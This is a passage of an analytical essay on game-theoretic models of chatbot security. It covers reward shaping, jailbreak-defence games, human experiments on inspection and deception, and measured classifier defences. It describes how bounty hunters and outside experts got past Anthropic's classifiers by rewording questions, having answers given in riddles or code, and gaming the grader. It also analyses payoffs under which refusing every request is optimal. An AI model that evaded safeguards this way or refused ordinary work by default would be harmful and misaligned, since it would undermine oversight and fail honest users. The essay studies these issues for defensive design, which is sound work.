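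A lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses a bicycle that has to reach a goal to illustrate the danger of rewarding progress. The bicycle loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal but deducts nothing extra for steps away from it. A step forward and a step back then earn 1 point in total, so riding in circles forever earns more than arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm observed this behaviour in 1998 in a simulated bicycle, which circled its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres.

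Ng, Harada and Russell published a solution in 1999. The designer gives each state s, meaning each situation the program can be in, a number Φ(s) called its potential. When the program moves from state s to state s′, it receives the additional reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. They proved that adding such rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. In the proof that Klassen presents, the additional rewards lower the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). The ranking of the actions therefore stays the same. In the bicycle example, each step away from the goal would now lose the 3 that a step towards it had earned.

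In tasks that end, such as conversations, the potential must also be zero in every final state, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Suppose the state "attacker identified" has a potential of b, all other states have a potential of zero, and there is no discounting. The chatbot then receives b when it identifies an attacker and loses it when the conversation ends.

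For the known attacker in the test above, with Δ₃ = 1.5 and a 90% chance of identification, returning the reward lowers the expected payoff of questioning from 1.2 to 0.75, so refusing at once, with a payoff of 1, is again the best choice. This kind of detection reward can guide the chatbot while it is learning, but it cannot make identification count for more in the final payoff.

Rewarding a chatbot only once for identifying an attacker does not make the reward harmless. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards written by language models, notes that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone stops a program from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which course of action the program prefers. Bonuses for every step are worse because they can favour longer tasks. A chatbot given a small reward for each suspicious reply, for example, would have a reason to keep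 asking questions.

Rewards that aren't potential-based may still be harmless. If Δ₃ were 1.04, for example, questioning a known attacker would be worth at most 0.99, so the chatbot would still refuse. But the operator would have to check every such case, because only potential-based rewards are guaranteed to be harmless whatever the other rewards are and however users behave.

The guarantee also requires the potentials to stay fixed, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. An operator might use a detector's suspicion score as the potential, so that the chatbot earns a reward whenever a question raises the score. If the operator retrains the detector in the meantime, the same conversation gets a different potential, and the original theorem no longer applies.

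Sometimes the operator wants the reward for identifying an attacker to change the chatbot's policy. If identification leads to a ban that prevents later attacks, or reveals a new attack method, the chatbot should give up some of its other payoffs to achieve it and should keep the reward. The same applies to the automated reviewer in the inspection game. Its credit for each attacker caught reduced attacks by giving it a lasting reason to inspect. If the reviewer had to return the credit at the end of each case, attackers would have no reason to expect more inspections, and the attack rate would not fall.

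## Game models of language-model services, solved and simulated

Bimaj's tree has a payoff for every outcome, though some of the numbers are questionable. Other games about language-model services, published in 2025 and 2026, have more developed mathematics or larger tests but omit some of these payoffs. In several, the defender gains nothing by serving an honest user, and in one, a successful attack only wastes computing time.

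### A defender with nothing to gain from answering

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get answers that a language model should withhold. The defender can accept a message, reject it, or redirect the user to something safer. The attacker sees the response before writing again. Each conversation ends in one of three ways:

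| | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Jailbreak** | −1 | +1 |
| **Blocked** | 0 | 0 |
| **Safe interaction** | 0 | 0 |

In this game, the defender gains nothing by serving an honest user. In Han and Zhu's example, a user asks for a fun fact, the model supplies one, and both sides get zero. The defender would also have got zero by rejecting the request, so D_H and the refusal threshold are both zero. The defender can always get zero, the highest payoff available, by refusing every message.

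Adding r for each honest user served would fix this only if the game also had honest users. Both players see everything that has happened, and the user is always "the attacker", even when asking for a fun fact. The model has no p, so the defender never has to weigh one type of user against the other.

The solution concept is a subgame-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender always picks the response that leaves it best off after the attacker's best reply. Backward induction finds this equilibrium by working out the best choices at the last message and using the resulting values to choose the response before it. Redirecting can be worse than rejecting because, although it avoids an immediate jailbreak, it gives the attacker another turn. Without r, the same argument counts against any helpful reply that keeps the conversation going.

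Nobody can work through every possible conversation, so Han and Zhu use a weaker condition, a local ε-equilibrium, which compares the attacker's result with the average result of similar messages. The defence counts as locally stable if the current message fails and the average success rate of similar messages is at most ε, a small number.

An ordinary ε-equilibrium would limit the attacker's best alternative, but this condition limits only the average one. With ε = 0.05, one similar message in twenty may still succeed, and an attacker who tries twenty has a 64% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. The condition also leaves out how well the defender serves honest users, so a chatbot that refuses everything satisfies it with ε = 0.

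Han and Zhu's defence, the "Purple Agent", stores messages that led to jailbreaks, either in the actual conversation or in its own simulations of what an attacker might try next. It refuses any new message that is close in meaning to a stored one, measured by the distance between numerical representations of the two messages, with a cut-off of 0.35. This distance is at most 2, so a cut-off of 2 would block everything after the first stored message, which would be an improvement under the game's payoffs. To choose a sensible cut-off, an operator would have to compare the extra attacks stopped, at k each, with the extra honest requests refused, at r each.

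The tests used an automated attacker with a fixed number of queries. It searched either without guidance or by concentrating on the lines of conversation that had worked best in trial runs. These are the average numbers of jailbreaks in 100 queries, over five runs, without and with the defence:

| Model | Unguided search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.8 → 7.2 | 46.4 → 17.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.2 → 19.4 | 33.8 → 27.2 |
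| Qwen-Plus | 29.4 → 7.4 | 31.0 → 18.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 26.2 → 14.2 | 36.0 → 23.4 |

The defence reduced jailbreaks in every case, but by a smaller percentage when the search was guided. On Qwen-Plus, for example, it reduced them by 75% against the unguided search and 42% against the guided one. A more capable attacker might make the reduction smaller still.

Han and Zhu argue that the defence is precise because it blocks few messages. In each run of 200 queries with guided search, it made about ten blocks based on simulated attacks and another ten based on real ones. But every message in the test came from the attacker, so these counts don't measure how many honest users the defence would turn away. Jailbreaks also fell by about 40 per run, and the roughly 20 blocks explain only part of that drop.

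### Safety games that add usefulness back

The same problem affects self-play training, in which one copy of a language model attacks and another defends. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) treats this as a zero-sum game and proves that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe response to any prompt. A refusal can be a safe response, so the theorem does not guarantee a useful chatbot. The training method adds further rewards and data to keep the conversation meaningful, which in effect restores a version of r.

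La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, also give the defender −1 for a harmful conversation and 0 otherwise. They prove that refusing everything is then an optimal strategy and forms part of a Nash equilibrium, as long as a conversation consisting only of refusals is harmless.

Their remedy is to consider only policies under which no attack succeeds, and choose the one most helpful to honest users in the worst case. This treats k as infinitely larger than r, so the base rate no longer matters. If a carer and a poisoner could have written the same conversation, and the next answer would complete the poisoner's plan, the defender has to refuse even if only one user in a million is a poisoner.

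The defender can still answer when the conversation as a whole rules out harm. La Malfa and colleagues prove that checking only a fixed number of recent messages is not enough in general, because the revealing detail may have come earlier. This is another reason for a medical chatbot to combine evidence across messages instead of scoring each one separately.

A defender could also pretend to comply with a malicious request, as in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026), by returning a harmless, uninformative answer that misleads the attacker about where the model is weak. The attacker's equilibrium payoff is then no higher than in the paper's basic game. For a medical chatbot, though, this would make false alarms worse, because a carer who gets a convincing but empty answer may not know to ask a pharmacist, as they would after a refusal.

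### Checking prompts before they reach the model

*Joint Optimization of Prompt Security and System Performance in Edge-Cloud LLM Systems* (Huang, Meng and Jia, 2025) studies a service in which users' prompts pass through a small nearby server (the "edge") before reaching a language model in the cloud. The defender owns the edge server and decides which prompts to check with a detector. If the detector flags a prompt, the user gets a message saying it is unsafe, and the language model never processes it.

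The defender wants to minimise a weighted sum of two quantities: the delay for honest users and the computing used. Write M for the computing that the language model needs for a prompt and m for what the detector needs. The computing used is then:

| Not checked | Checked and passed | Checked and flagged |
|---|---|---|
| M | M + m | m |

The model leaves out the harm from a successful attack. A malicious prompt matters only because it uses computing and slows the service for others. Ignoring delay and detector errors, checking a prompt saves computing when the probability that it is malicious is greater than m/M, where m is the computing the detector needs and M is the computing the language model needs. If the detector needs a fiftieth as much computing as the language model, the threshold is 2%, however harmful the request.

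The model also penalizes false alarms too little. Huang and colleagues say that false alarms add to honest users' delay, but each one also saves the computing needed to produce an answer. The defender loses nothing for leaving an honest user without an answer.

The defender's payoff in the game no longer includes the saving from flagged prompts. Every term for a check is positive, so each check raises the total that the defender is trying to minimise, and the best number of checks would be zero. The game still helps determine which prompts to check, but a separate procedure sets the number by adding checks one at a time until the next would raise the total by more than a preset limit.

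To choose the prompts, the defender updates its belief that each one is safe. It combines the latest detection result with a search of a vector database, which stores known benign and malicious prompts as lists of numbers so that similar ones are easy to find. Suppose the belief is 80%, the latest detection result favours neither side, and the prompt's similarity is 0.3 to the benign examples and 0.9 to the malicious ones. The similarities become weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and the new belief is

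(0.25 × 0.80) / (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20) ≈ 0.57.

This has the form of Bayes' rule, but, like Bimaj's scores, the similarities are not the probabilities that the rule requires.

Attackers in the game choose which server to use, but chance decides whether they send a malicious or a benign prompt. An attacker who sends a benign prompt counts as a benign user for that stage. Identifying a disguised attacker therefore earns no credit, and Huang and colleagues treat flagging the attacker's benign prompt as an error that adds to delay. This makes sense if the only harm is wasted computing, but it would not suit an operator who wants to close attackers' accounts.

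#### The test bed

Huang and colleagues built the system with three edge servers and one cloud server running Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, a small language model. They first tested the detector on 262 malicious and 200 benign prompts from public datasets. Its precision and recall imply that it missed about 32 malicious prompts and flagged about six benign ones, which is close to the 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate in the earlier detector example. However, more than half of the test prompts were malicious. If only 1% of prompts were malicious, only about 23% of those flagged would be malicious.

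The main experiment had 20 users, four of them attackers, and five stages of 75 seconds. It compared the game-based method with checking nothing, checking everything, choosing prompts to check by evolutionary search, and using the game-based method without the vector database. The full method had the lowest delay of the five. Compared with checking nothing, it reduced honest users' delay per token (a word or part of a word) by about 16%, and the use of graphics memory and processing by about 18% each.

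Without the database, the game-based method used more memory and processing than checking everything. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from better estimates of which prompts are malicious, and less from the game.

The comparison did not count the harmful answers that reached attackers under each method. With the same detector, checking only some prompts catches at most as many attacks as checking all of them. Whether the shorter delay is worth the missed attacks depends on k, which is not included in the payoffs.

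### Proposals with open payoffs

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose Stackelberg security games for three tasks: auditing training data, testing models before release, and deciding which model to use for which job. The targets might be fields such as coding, where errors are more frequent, and medicine, where they do more harm. A limited number of reviewers take the place of the guards.

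Kim and colleagues do not solve a model, and they cite estimating the payoffs as a main difficulty. Their payoffs have the usual form for covered and uncovered targets, which leaves out false alarms, such as an auditor discarding an honest contributor's feedback.

In *When AI Meets AI*, a short research proposal, Li (2026) plans a game between an AI attacker and an AI defender that deploys decoys. The defender's payoff "balances attack detection gains, resource costs, and time consumed", but Li leaves the formula for later. These terms include a detection reward b but no harm k from missed attacks. Li's attacker responds after observing the defender's action, as in the inspection game with a defender who moves first. There, a defender with b above zero and k equal to zero would prefer to attract attacks, so Li's final formula will need a term for harm. The planned experiments would at least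 measure successful defences separately from how much the defender learns about the attacker's methods.

In *LLM Semantic Signaling Game and Mechanism Design* (Zhu, 2026), the language model writes for a sender who may be a fraudster, so the receiver, rather than the chatbot, has to judge the message. The private type is the receiver's awareness, meaning which features of the language the receiver notices. One proposed remedy is to penalise senders for instructing the model to deceive, so that they all settle on harmless messages. In Zhu's numerical experiments, these penalties reduce successful phishing, as does changing what receivers notice.

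A penalty of this kind applies whether or not the attacker is detected, unlike the loss f in the inspection game. If the model or its provider makes deception harder, attacks become less attractive, and the defender has no inspections to cut back in response.

### The payoffs compared

| Model | Is a block rewarded? | Is a miss charged? | Is a false alarm charged? | Is identification rewarded? | Does the attacker respond? |
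|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Zhu | No | Yes, −1 | No | No | Yes; a search algorithm in the tests |
| La Malfa and colleagues, safety game | No | Yes, −1 | No; the remedy adds helpfulness | No | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Only as computing saved | Only as computing wasted | Only as delay | No | Only by choosing a server |
| Kim and colleagues | The modeller decides | Yes, relative to a block | No | Not separately | Yes |
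| Li | Open | Open | Open | Yes, amount open | Yes |
| Bimaj | Yes, +k | Yes, −k | Yes, −r | Yes, but Δ₃ has no value | Only in words |

None of these models has a detection reward with a stated value, so they provide no evidence about how large the reward should be or how a chatbot behaves when it receives one.

### What a simulation can show

A simulation can test how well a policy does under the payoffs its designers chose, and it can expose payoffs that lead to absurd policies, but it cannot show that the payoffs are right. Han and Zhu's tests count jailbreaks, the only outcome with a non-zero payoff in their game, and a chatbot that refused every request would have had no jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues' measurements of delay are informative even if their payoffs are wrong, but delay is one of the things their method is designed to reduce.

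Results are more useful when researchers report successful attacks and refused honest users separately, so that each operator can apply its own values of k and r. La Malfa and colleagues do this for models trained by self-play. The table below converts their results into counts for 10,000 users, of whom 100 are attackers with one attempt each. "Held-out" prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts, and WildJailbreak is a separate benchmark.

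| Model and test | Fewer successful attacks | More honest users refused | Training is worthwhile if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.6, held-out** | 9.3 | 30 | 3r |
| **Qwen3.6, WildJailbreak** | 8.1 | 525 | 65r |
| **Gemma 4, WildJailbreak** | 5.9 | 1,040 | 176r |

An operator for whom k is twenty times r would use the trained Qwen model based on the first result but reject it based on the second. The first result is also fragile, because the increase in refusals appears to come from a single refusal across three tests of 100 benign prompts.

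## Experiments in which people and language models play the games

A simulated attacker follows its programmer's assumptions, so it cannot show whether real attackers respond to a defender's payoffs as the equilibria predict. Experiments with people offer some evidence, but most come from research on crime and network security, where participants attack bank balances and computers rather than chatbots.

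### Thieves and inspectors

In the inspection game, a heavier penalty lowers only the inspection rate, and a larger detection reward lowers only the attack rate. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) tested the prediction about penalties on 196 people. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) appears to use the same data and describes the design in detail.

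The participants, students in Leipzig, first earned money in a quiz. Half then played as potential thieves and half as inspectors for 30 rounds. In each round, two potential thieves could steal from each other, and two inspectors could each pay to check one of them. The players were anonymous and the groups changed at random, so nobody could build a reputation. In this respect the thieves resembled chatbot users who open a new account for every conversation.

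A theft brought the thief 5 points and took 10 from the victim. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. A caught thief kept the 5 points but paid a penalty of 6 in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half, so the net loss f was 1 or 20. Inspectors lost nothing when a theft went undetected, so k was zero and the detection reward was their only reason to inspect. The predicted theft rate is therefore 5/10, or 50%, under both penalties, while the predicted inspection rate falls from 83% under the smaller penalty to 20% under the larger one.

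In fact, both rates fell. According to the estimates in Rauhut's 2006 conference slides, the heavy penalty lowered theft by 21 percentage points, where theory predicts no change, and inspection by 15 points, where it predicts 63. For the sessions that began with the heavy penalty, the same estimates imply roughly these rates:

| | Theft, predicted | Theft, estimated | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, estimated |
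|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Light penalty** | 50% | 69% | 83% | 60–65% |
| **Heavy penalty** | 50% | 48% | 20% | 46% |

At these rates, many players could have scored more points by choosing differently. Under the light penalty, a theft gained the thief a little over 1 point on average and an inspection gained the inspector about 2, so thieves should have stolen every time and inspectors should have inspected every time. Under the heavy penalty, a theft lost the thief about 6.5 points on average, yet the players still stole almost half the time.

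Rauhut and Junker compared the results with simulated players who made random errors, either in judging what others were doing or in the decision itself. They conclude that people make both kinds of error, and that these errors are why penalties deter theft. If so, Tsebelis was partly right, since the inspectors inspected less when the penalty rose, but not by enough to cancel the deterrent effect.

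The difference in stakes may partly explain why the thieves reacted more strongly than the inspectors. According to the slides, a point was worth 10 cents to thieves but only 2 cents to inspectors. Catching a thief therefore earned an inspector a net 10 cents, while a thief caught under the heavy penalty lost €2. A provider with millions of conversations to review might adjust its inspections more carefully than these inspectors did.

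Rauhut's 2015 experiment is more relevant to a detection reward because it varied how much inspectors earned for catching a thief. It again divided its 200 participants into potential thieves and inspectors. Larger rewards reduced theft, as predicted, but they also increased inspections, which the theory predicted would stay constant. Rauhut distinguishes the effect of a player's incentives on the opponent from their effect on the player's own behaviour. In equilibrium only the opponent's behaviour changes, but in the experiment both did.

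This weakens the prediction that a defender who values each catch more will catch fewer attackers. In the earlier example, a reward of 10 halved the attack rate to 5%, which cut catches from 5% to 2.5% of encounters. If attacks fell only to 7% and inspections rose from 50% to 75%, catches would instead rise slightly from 5% to 5.25%. The extra inspections would fall mostly on honest users. The 2009 Leipzig experiment doesn't measure how much they would harm a chatbot's users, because an unnecessary inspection in that experiment lowered only the inspector's payoff.

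*Encouraging compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for breaking a rule with bonuses for obeying it. Standard theory predicts that in their game fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them, whereas Tsebelis argued that neither has any effect. The difference between these predictions makes sense if the inspector collects the fines and pays the bonuses, because they then also change the inspector's payoffs.

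In the same example, a fine of 10 that goes to the inspector has the same effect as a detection reward of 10. If the inspector must instead pay a bonus of 1 to everyone it checks and finds honest, checking becomes less attractive and the attack rate rises from 10% to 18%. A chatbot provider that compensated carers for answering its questions would face the same problem.

The fines were effective in the experiment, but this supports the theory only for fines that also benefit the inspector. A provider that closes an attacker's account collects nothing from the attacker.

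### Warnings that may be false

*Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) used an online game to study how people respond when a defender who cannot watch everything pretends to be watching. Players took the role of employees trying to steal data from six computers. At any time, security analysts were watching two of the computers. For each computer, players could see the reward for a successful attack, the penalty for being caught and how often an analyst watched it. After choosing a computer, they sometimes saw a warning that it was being watched, and could then continue or withdraw for zero points.

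The warning always appeared when an analyst was watching, and about half the time when none was. One computer, for example, had a reward and a penalty of 5 points each. An analyst watched it 36% of the time and false warnings appeared another 36% of the time, so half of all warnings were true and attacking after a warning had an expected payoff of zero. A perfectly rational player would be indifferent between attacking and withdrawing, and the theory assumes that an indifferent attacker withdraws.

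Cranford and colleagues analysed 290 players, each of whom made 100 decisions after a short practice round:

| | Players | Predicted attack rate | Observed attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No warnings** | 96 | 100% | 98.4% |
| **Warnings, some of them false** | 98 | 33% | 79.4% |
| **The same, with the share of false warnings stated** | 96 | 33% | 81.1% |

The warnings reduced attacks by less than 20 percentage points, instead of the 67 expected if players had heeded every warning. About two-thirds of the chosen computers should have shown a warning, so players must have ignored roughly 70% or more of the warnings. Telling players how often the warnings were false made no difference.

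Much of the gap may come from the assumption about indifferent attackers, because attacking after a warning was no worse on average than withdrawing. The defender could make withdrawal clearly better by bluffing less. If false warnings for the computer in the example appeared half as often, two-thirds of warnings would be true, and attacking after a warning would lose about 1.7 points on average. But attackers would then see no warning more often, and could attack safely when they did.

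The same concern applies to the chatbot that commits to refusing 11% of flagged users, because that policy relies on attackers noticing that disguise leaves them slightly worse off. The thieves in Leipzig often ignored much larger differences in payoff. Refusing only 5% of flagged users would make disguise clearly unattractive, but would also cut the policy's net benefit by more than half.

Cranford and colleagues explain the players' behaviour with a model of memory. Their simulated attacker predicts the result of an attack from the results of similar past attacks, giving more weight to recent ones. An attacker who has ignored a few false warnings without being caught will therefore expect not to be caught the next time. The simulated attack rates closely matched those of the human players. Cranford, Ou and colleagues (2023) later designed a warning scheme, Confusion Signaling, to account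 for attackers' uncertainty.

A chatbot that falsely claimed to pass conversations to a human reviewer would presumably lose credibility in the same way if attackers returned often. An attacker who needs only one answer would have no earlier attempts to learn from. The players in the experiment also had little to lose, since each point was worth 2 cents and the largest penalty was 20 cents, and the instructions told them to steal. In a 2019 presentation, Gonzalez acknowledged that simplified games of this kind may be too generic for particular security problems.

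### Professional attackers and decoys

The Tularosa study used a more realistic task, and its participants were red-teamers, security specialists whom organisations hire to attack their systems and find weaknesses. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 123 of the 139 participants. They excluded the others mainly because of problems with data collection and a late start.

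Each red-teamer spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. For about half of them, the network also contained 50 decoys, which looked real in a scan but which no attack could break into. Some participants in each group read in their instructions that there might be deception on the network, whether or not there were any decoys. The averages per participant were:

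| | No decoys, no notice | No decoys, notice | Decoys, no notice | Decoys, notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| **Successful break-ins reported** | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| **Alerts for one well-known attack on real machines** | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |

Decoys clearly hindered the attackers, especially those who had been warned. Only six participants in the groups with decoys extracted valuable files, compared with 13 in the groups without, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence that a warning works without decoys is weaker. Warned participants reported fewer break-ins, but they used EternalBlue against real machines as often as unwarned participants did. This well-known attack exploits a Windows flaw that the researchers had deliberately left open.

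Among the participants facing decoys, those who had received the notice reached a decoy after an average of 12 minutes, compared with 21 for the others, and aimed one type of attack at twice as many decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that these participants went looking for the deception. This is useful to a defender who values detection, because decoy alerts are rarely false alarms.

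Participants who faced decoys without being warned kept trying attacks that could not work. Their screens showed about 3,000 failure messages for the EternalBlue exploit, compared with roughly 1,100 in each of the other groups. A chatbot might waste attackers' time in the same way by giving them harmless, useless answers, but it could also give those answers to honest users by mistake. The simulated network had no honest users, so the experiment did not test for this.

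The results also have limits as evidence about criminals. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues note that some participants may have been less cautious because they faced no consequences if caught. The researchers compared many measures and left out pairwise comparisons without significant differences, so a few of the smaller effects could be due to chance. The red-teamers also had only one day, while a real attacker could learn to recognise decoys and return.

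### After a blocked command

In *A Qualitative Empirical Analysis of Human Post-Exploitation Behavior*, Schneider, Fraunholz and Krohmer (2021) observed people who had chosen to break into servers. They set up three honeypots on rented servers and leaked the passwords online to attract human attackers. To keep out automated programs, they used strong passwords and blocked addresses with repeated failed logins.

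One honeypot allowed every command. The other two sometimes blocked a command with an error message or answered it with an insult. Schneider and colleagues hoped that attackers would try something else after a block, or reply to an insult and reveal more about themselves. In their game, the defender's payoff includes what it learns from these reactions, minus a loss if the honeypot behaves so implausibly that the attacker leaves.

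They calculated that a honeypot should allow, block and insult a third of the time each, and gave one of the honeypots these probabilities. But their own analysis suggests that any other mixture would be just as good. In that analysis, attackers do best by attacking, whatever the honeypot does, so a defender who is willing to randomise must be indifferent between the three responses.

The honeypots recorded 230 sessions. The honeypot that allowed everything held attackers longest, with a median of 235 seconds, compared with 119 for the one with equal probabilities. However, the latter had only 14 sessions, which Schneider and colleagues accept is too few for a proper comparison.

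The commands that attackers typed are more informative. After a block or an insult, most attackers repeated the command. One visitor, who apparently returned for nine sessions, tried to install software for mining cryptocurrency, then to gain administrator rights, and then to delete the whole system. When none of this worked, the visitor seemed to blame the network settings. No block or insult led an attacker to reveal anything new. The honeypots collected more information by saving copies of the files that attackers downloaded, which they would have done even without the blocks and insults.

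If the defender counts commands, repeated commands make a session look more productive, and rewarding detection for every suspicious message would have the same fault. A repeated question can still be useful evidence that a user is an attacker if honest users are more likely than attackers to give up, but the honeypot data cannot show whether they are.

Schneider and colleagues were also surprised that a third of the visitors to the honeypot that allowed everything logged in and then did nothing, because leaving is never the best choice in their game. They suggest that the visitors may have suspected a trap or just been curious whether the leaked password worked. If they were curious, then some honeypot visitors mean no harm, and rewarding every login would mean treating them as attackers.

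### Language models as players

An attacker can also use a language model to hold the conversation, and the model can play far more than 30 rounds. The fact that people learn slowly therefore offers little protection against automated attacks, but this does not show that language models play as equilibrium theory predicts.

In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025) had agents based on four language models play two standard games, a one-round zero-sum game and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The agents played in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese.

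The final payoffs depended on the agents' personalities and on whether the agents knew there would be further rounds. Game theory can explain an effect of further rounds, because a player may cooperate now to avoid retaliation later. The payoffs also changed with the language, which is harder to explain because translating a game does not change its rules or equilibria. Proverbio and colleagues warn that models may behave differently when deployed in different countries.

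Neither game has a hidden type or a detector, so the results do not show how well a language model would imitate a carer. They matter more for a provider that uses language models to simulate attackers when setting its refusal policy. If the simulated attackers play only in English, the provider may misjudge how often attackers would use disguise in Arabic, even if the payoffs are identical. Running the simulation in every language the chatbot supports would reveal such differences, but it could not show which version, if any, resembles human attackers.

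## Defences measured on language models and in services

Most of the numbers in the preceding examples are invented: 1% of users are attackers, a detector catches 90% of them, and a successful attack is twenty times as bad as a needless refusal. Tests of working defences can provide measured values for some of these numbers, mainly the detection and false-alarm rates.

### Classifiers that screen every conversation

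Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe two language models that Anthropic trained to screen conversations with its chatbot, Claude. One checks the user's message, and the other checks Claude's reply as it appears and stops the reply if it looks harmful. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples that follow a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, the list allows explanations of household chemicals but forbids help with acquiring restricted ones.

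Anthropic tested two versions. In the first test, about 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, for bounties of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would extract detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic.

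The second test used automated attacks and an improved version that covered only chemical weapons. Claude alone blocked 14% of the attacks, and Claude with the classifiers blocked 95%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They also increased the computing needed by 23.7%. The evidence about determined human attackers therefore comes from a different system than the evidence of a small rise in refusals.

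The second set of figures can go into the formula for expected payoffs. Leaving computing aside, the classifiers are worthwhile when

p × 0.81 × k > (1 − p) × 0.0038 × r.

If k is twenty times r, this holds when more than about one user in 4,300 is an attacker. For a chemical weapon, k is presumably so much larger that the classifiers would be justified even if attackers were far rarer.

The extra computing may matter more to the operator than the extra refusals, because it applies to every conversation. If computing an ordinary answer costs the operator more than 1.6% of r, a 23.7% increase in that cost lowers the operator's payoff more than refusing another 0.38% of users does.

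The bounty hunters were attackers with f = 0, because they lost nothing when the classifiers blocked them. Anthropic also told them which of their answers had counted as successes. A real attacker who could lose an account would probably try less often. But the bounties may have been too small to elicit the best attacks, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

The most successful participants mostly exploited the grading. They reworded questions until they were barely harmful, or obtained very long answers that happened to contain the phrases the grader checked for. A count of successful attacks can therefore overstate what attackers gained.

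Sharma and colleagues also offer a rough model of k, in which building a weapon takes many steps and the attacker needs help with each. If the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, they get all ten only 0.6% of the time. An imperfect defence therefore looks much better in this model than it would against a poisoner, who may need only one answer.

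### A cheap check before a costly one

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, aimed to reduce the computation the classifiers need. They also fixed a weakness in the older design, whose output classifier read Claude's reply without the question. Attackers had evaded that classifier by having Claude answer in riddles or coded language. The new classifiers read the question and the reply together.

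Participants again attacked each system, this time with eight target questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Added computing (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate input and output classifiers (older design)** | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
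| **One classifier for question and reply** | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| **Cheap classifier, then a costly one** | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| **Probe, then a costly classifier** | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe in the last system applies a simple formula to numbers that Claude already computes while writing its reply, so it adds almost no computing. It screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier that needs more computing. The final decision uses a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores. Five in 10,000 exchanges end in a refusal.

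The design is well established. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, whose first layer used little computation to discard most of the candidates.

Passing an exchange to the second check is a lot like asking a clarifying question, because both postpone the choice between allowing and refusing, and both incur c only for the users the chatbot is unsure about. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first check because each one leads to another check instead of a refusal.

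Users don't see the second check, so unlike a question, it doesn't burden honest users or hint to attackers which answers would seem innocent. But it uses the same text as the first check, so it helps only if its errors are different. Encouragingly, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. If a poisoner writes exactly what a carer would write, however, neither check can distinguish them, and only a question could reveal anything new.

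The large saving in computing is well supported, but the evidence that the last system is also harder to break is weaker. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the system with two successive classifiers, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

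Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Most of that improvement seems to come from something other than the new design, such as stricter limits on refusals, because the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% in their own comparison of the two designs.

#### What the refusal rate says about p

If a share p of exchanges are attacks, a classifier with detection rate d and false-alarm rate e refuses a share pd + (1 − p)e of all exchanges. So p can be at most the refusal rate divided by d. If the last system catches 95% of attacks, at most about one exchange in 1,900 is an attack of the kind it looks for. If attackers disguise themselves so well that it catches only 5%, up to 1% of exchanges could be attacks at the same refusal rate, so this limit on p is least informative about disguised attackers.

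#### What disguise costs an attacker

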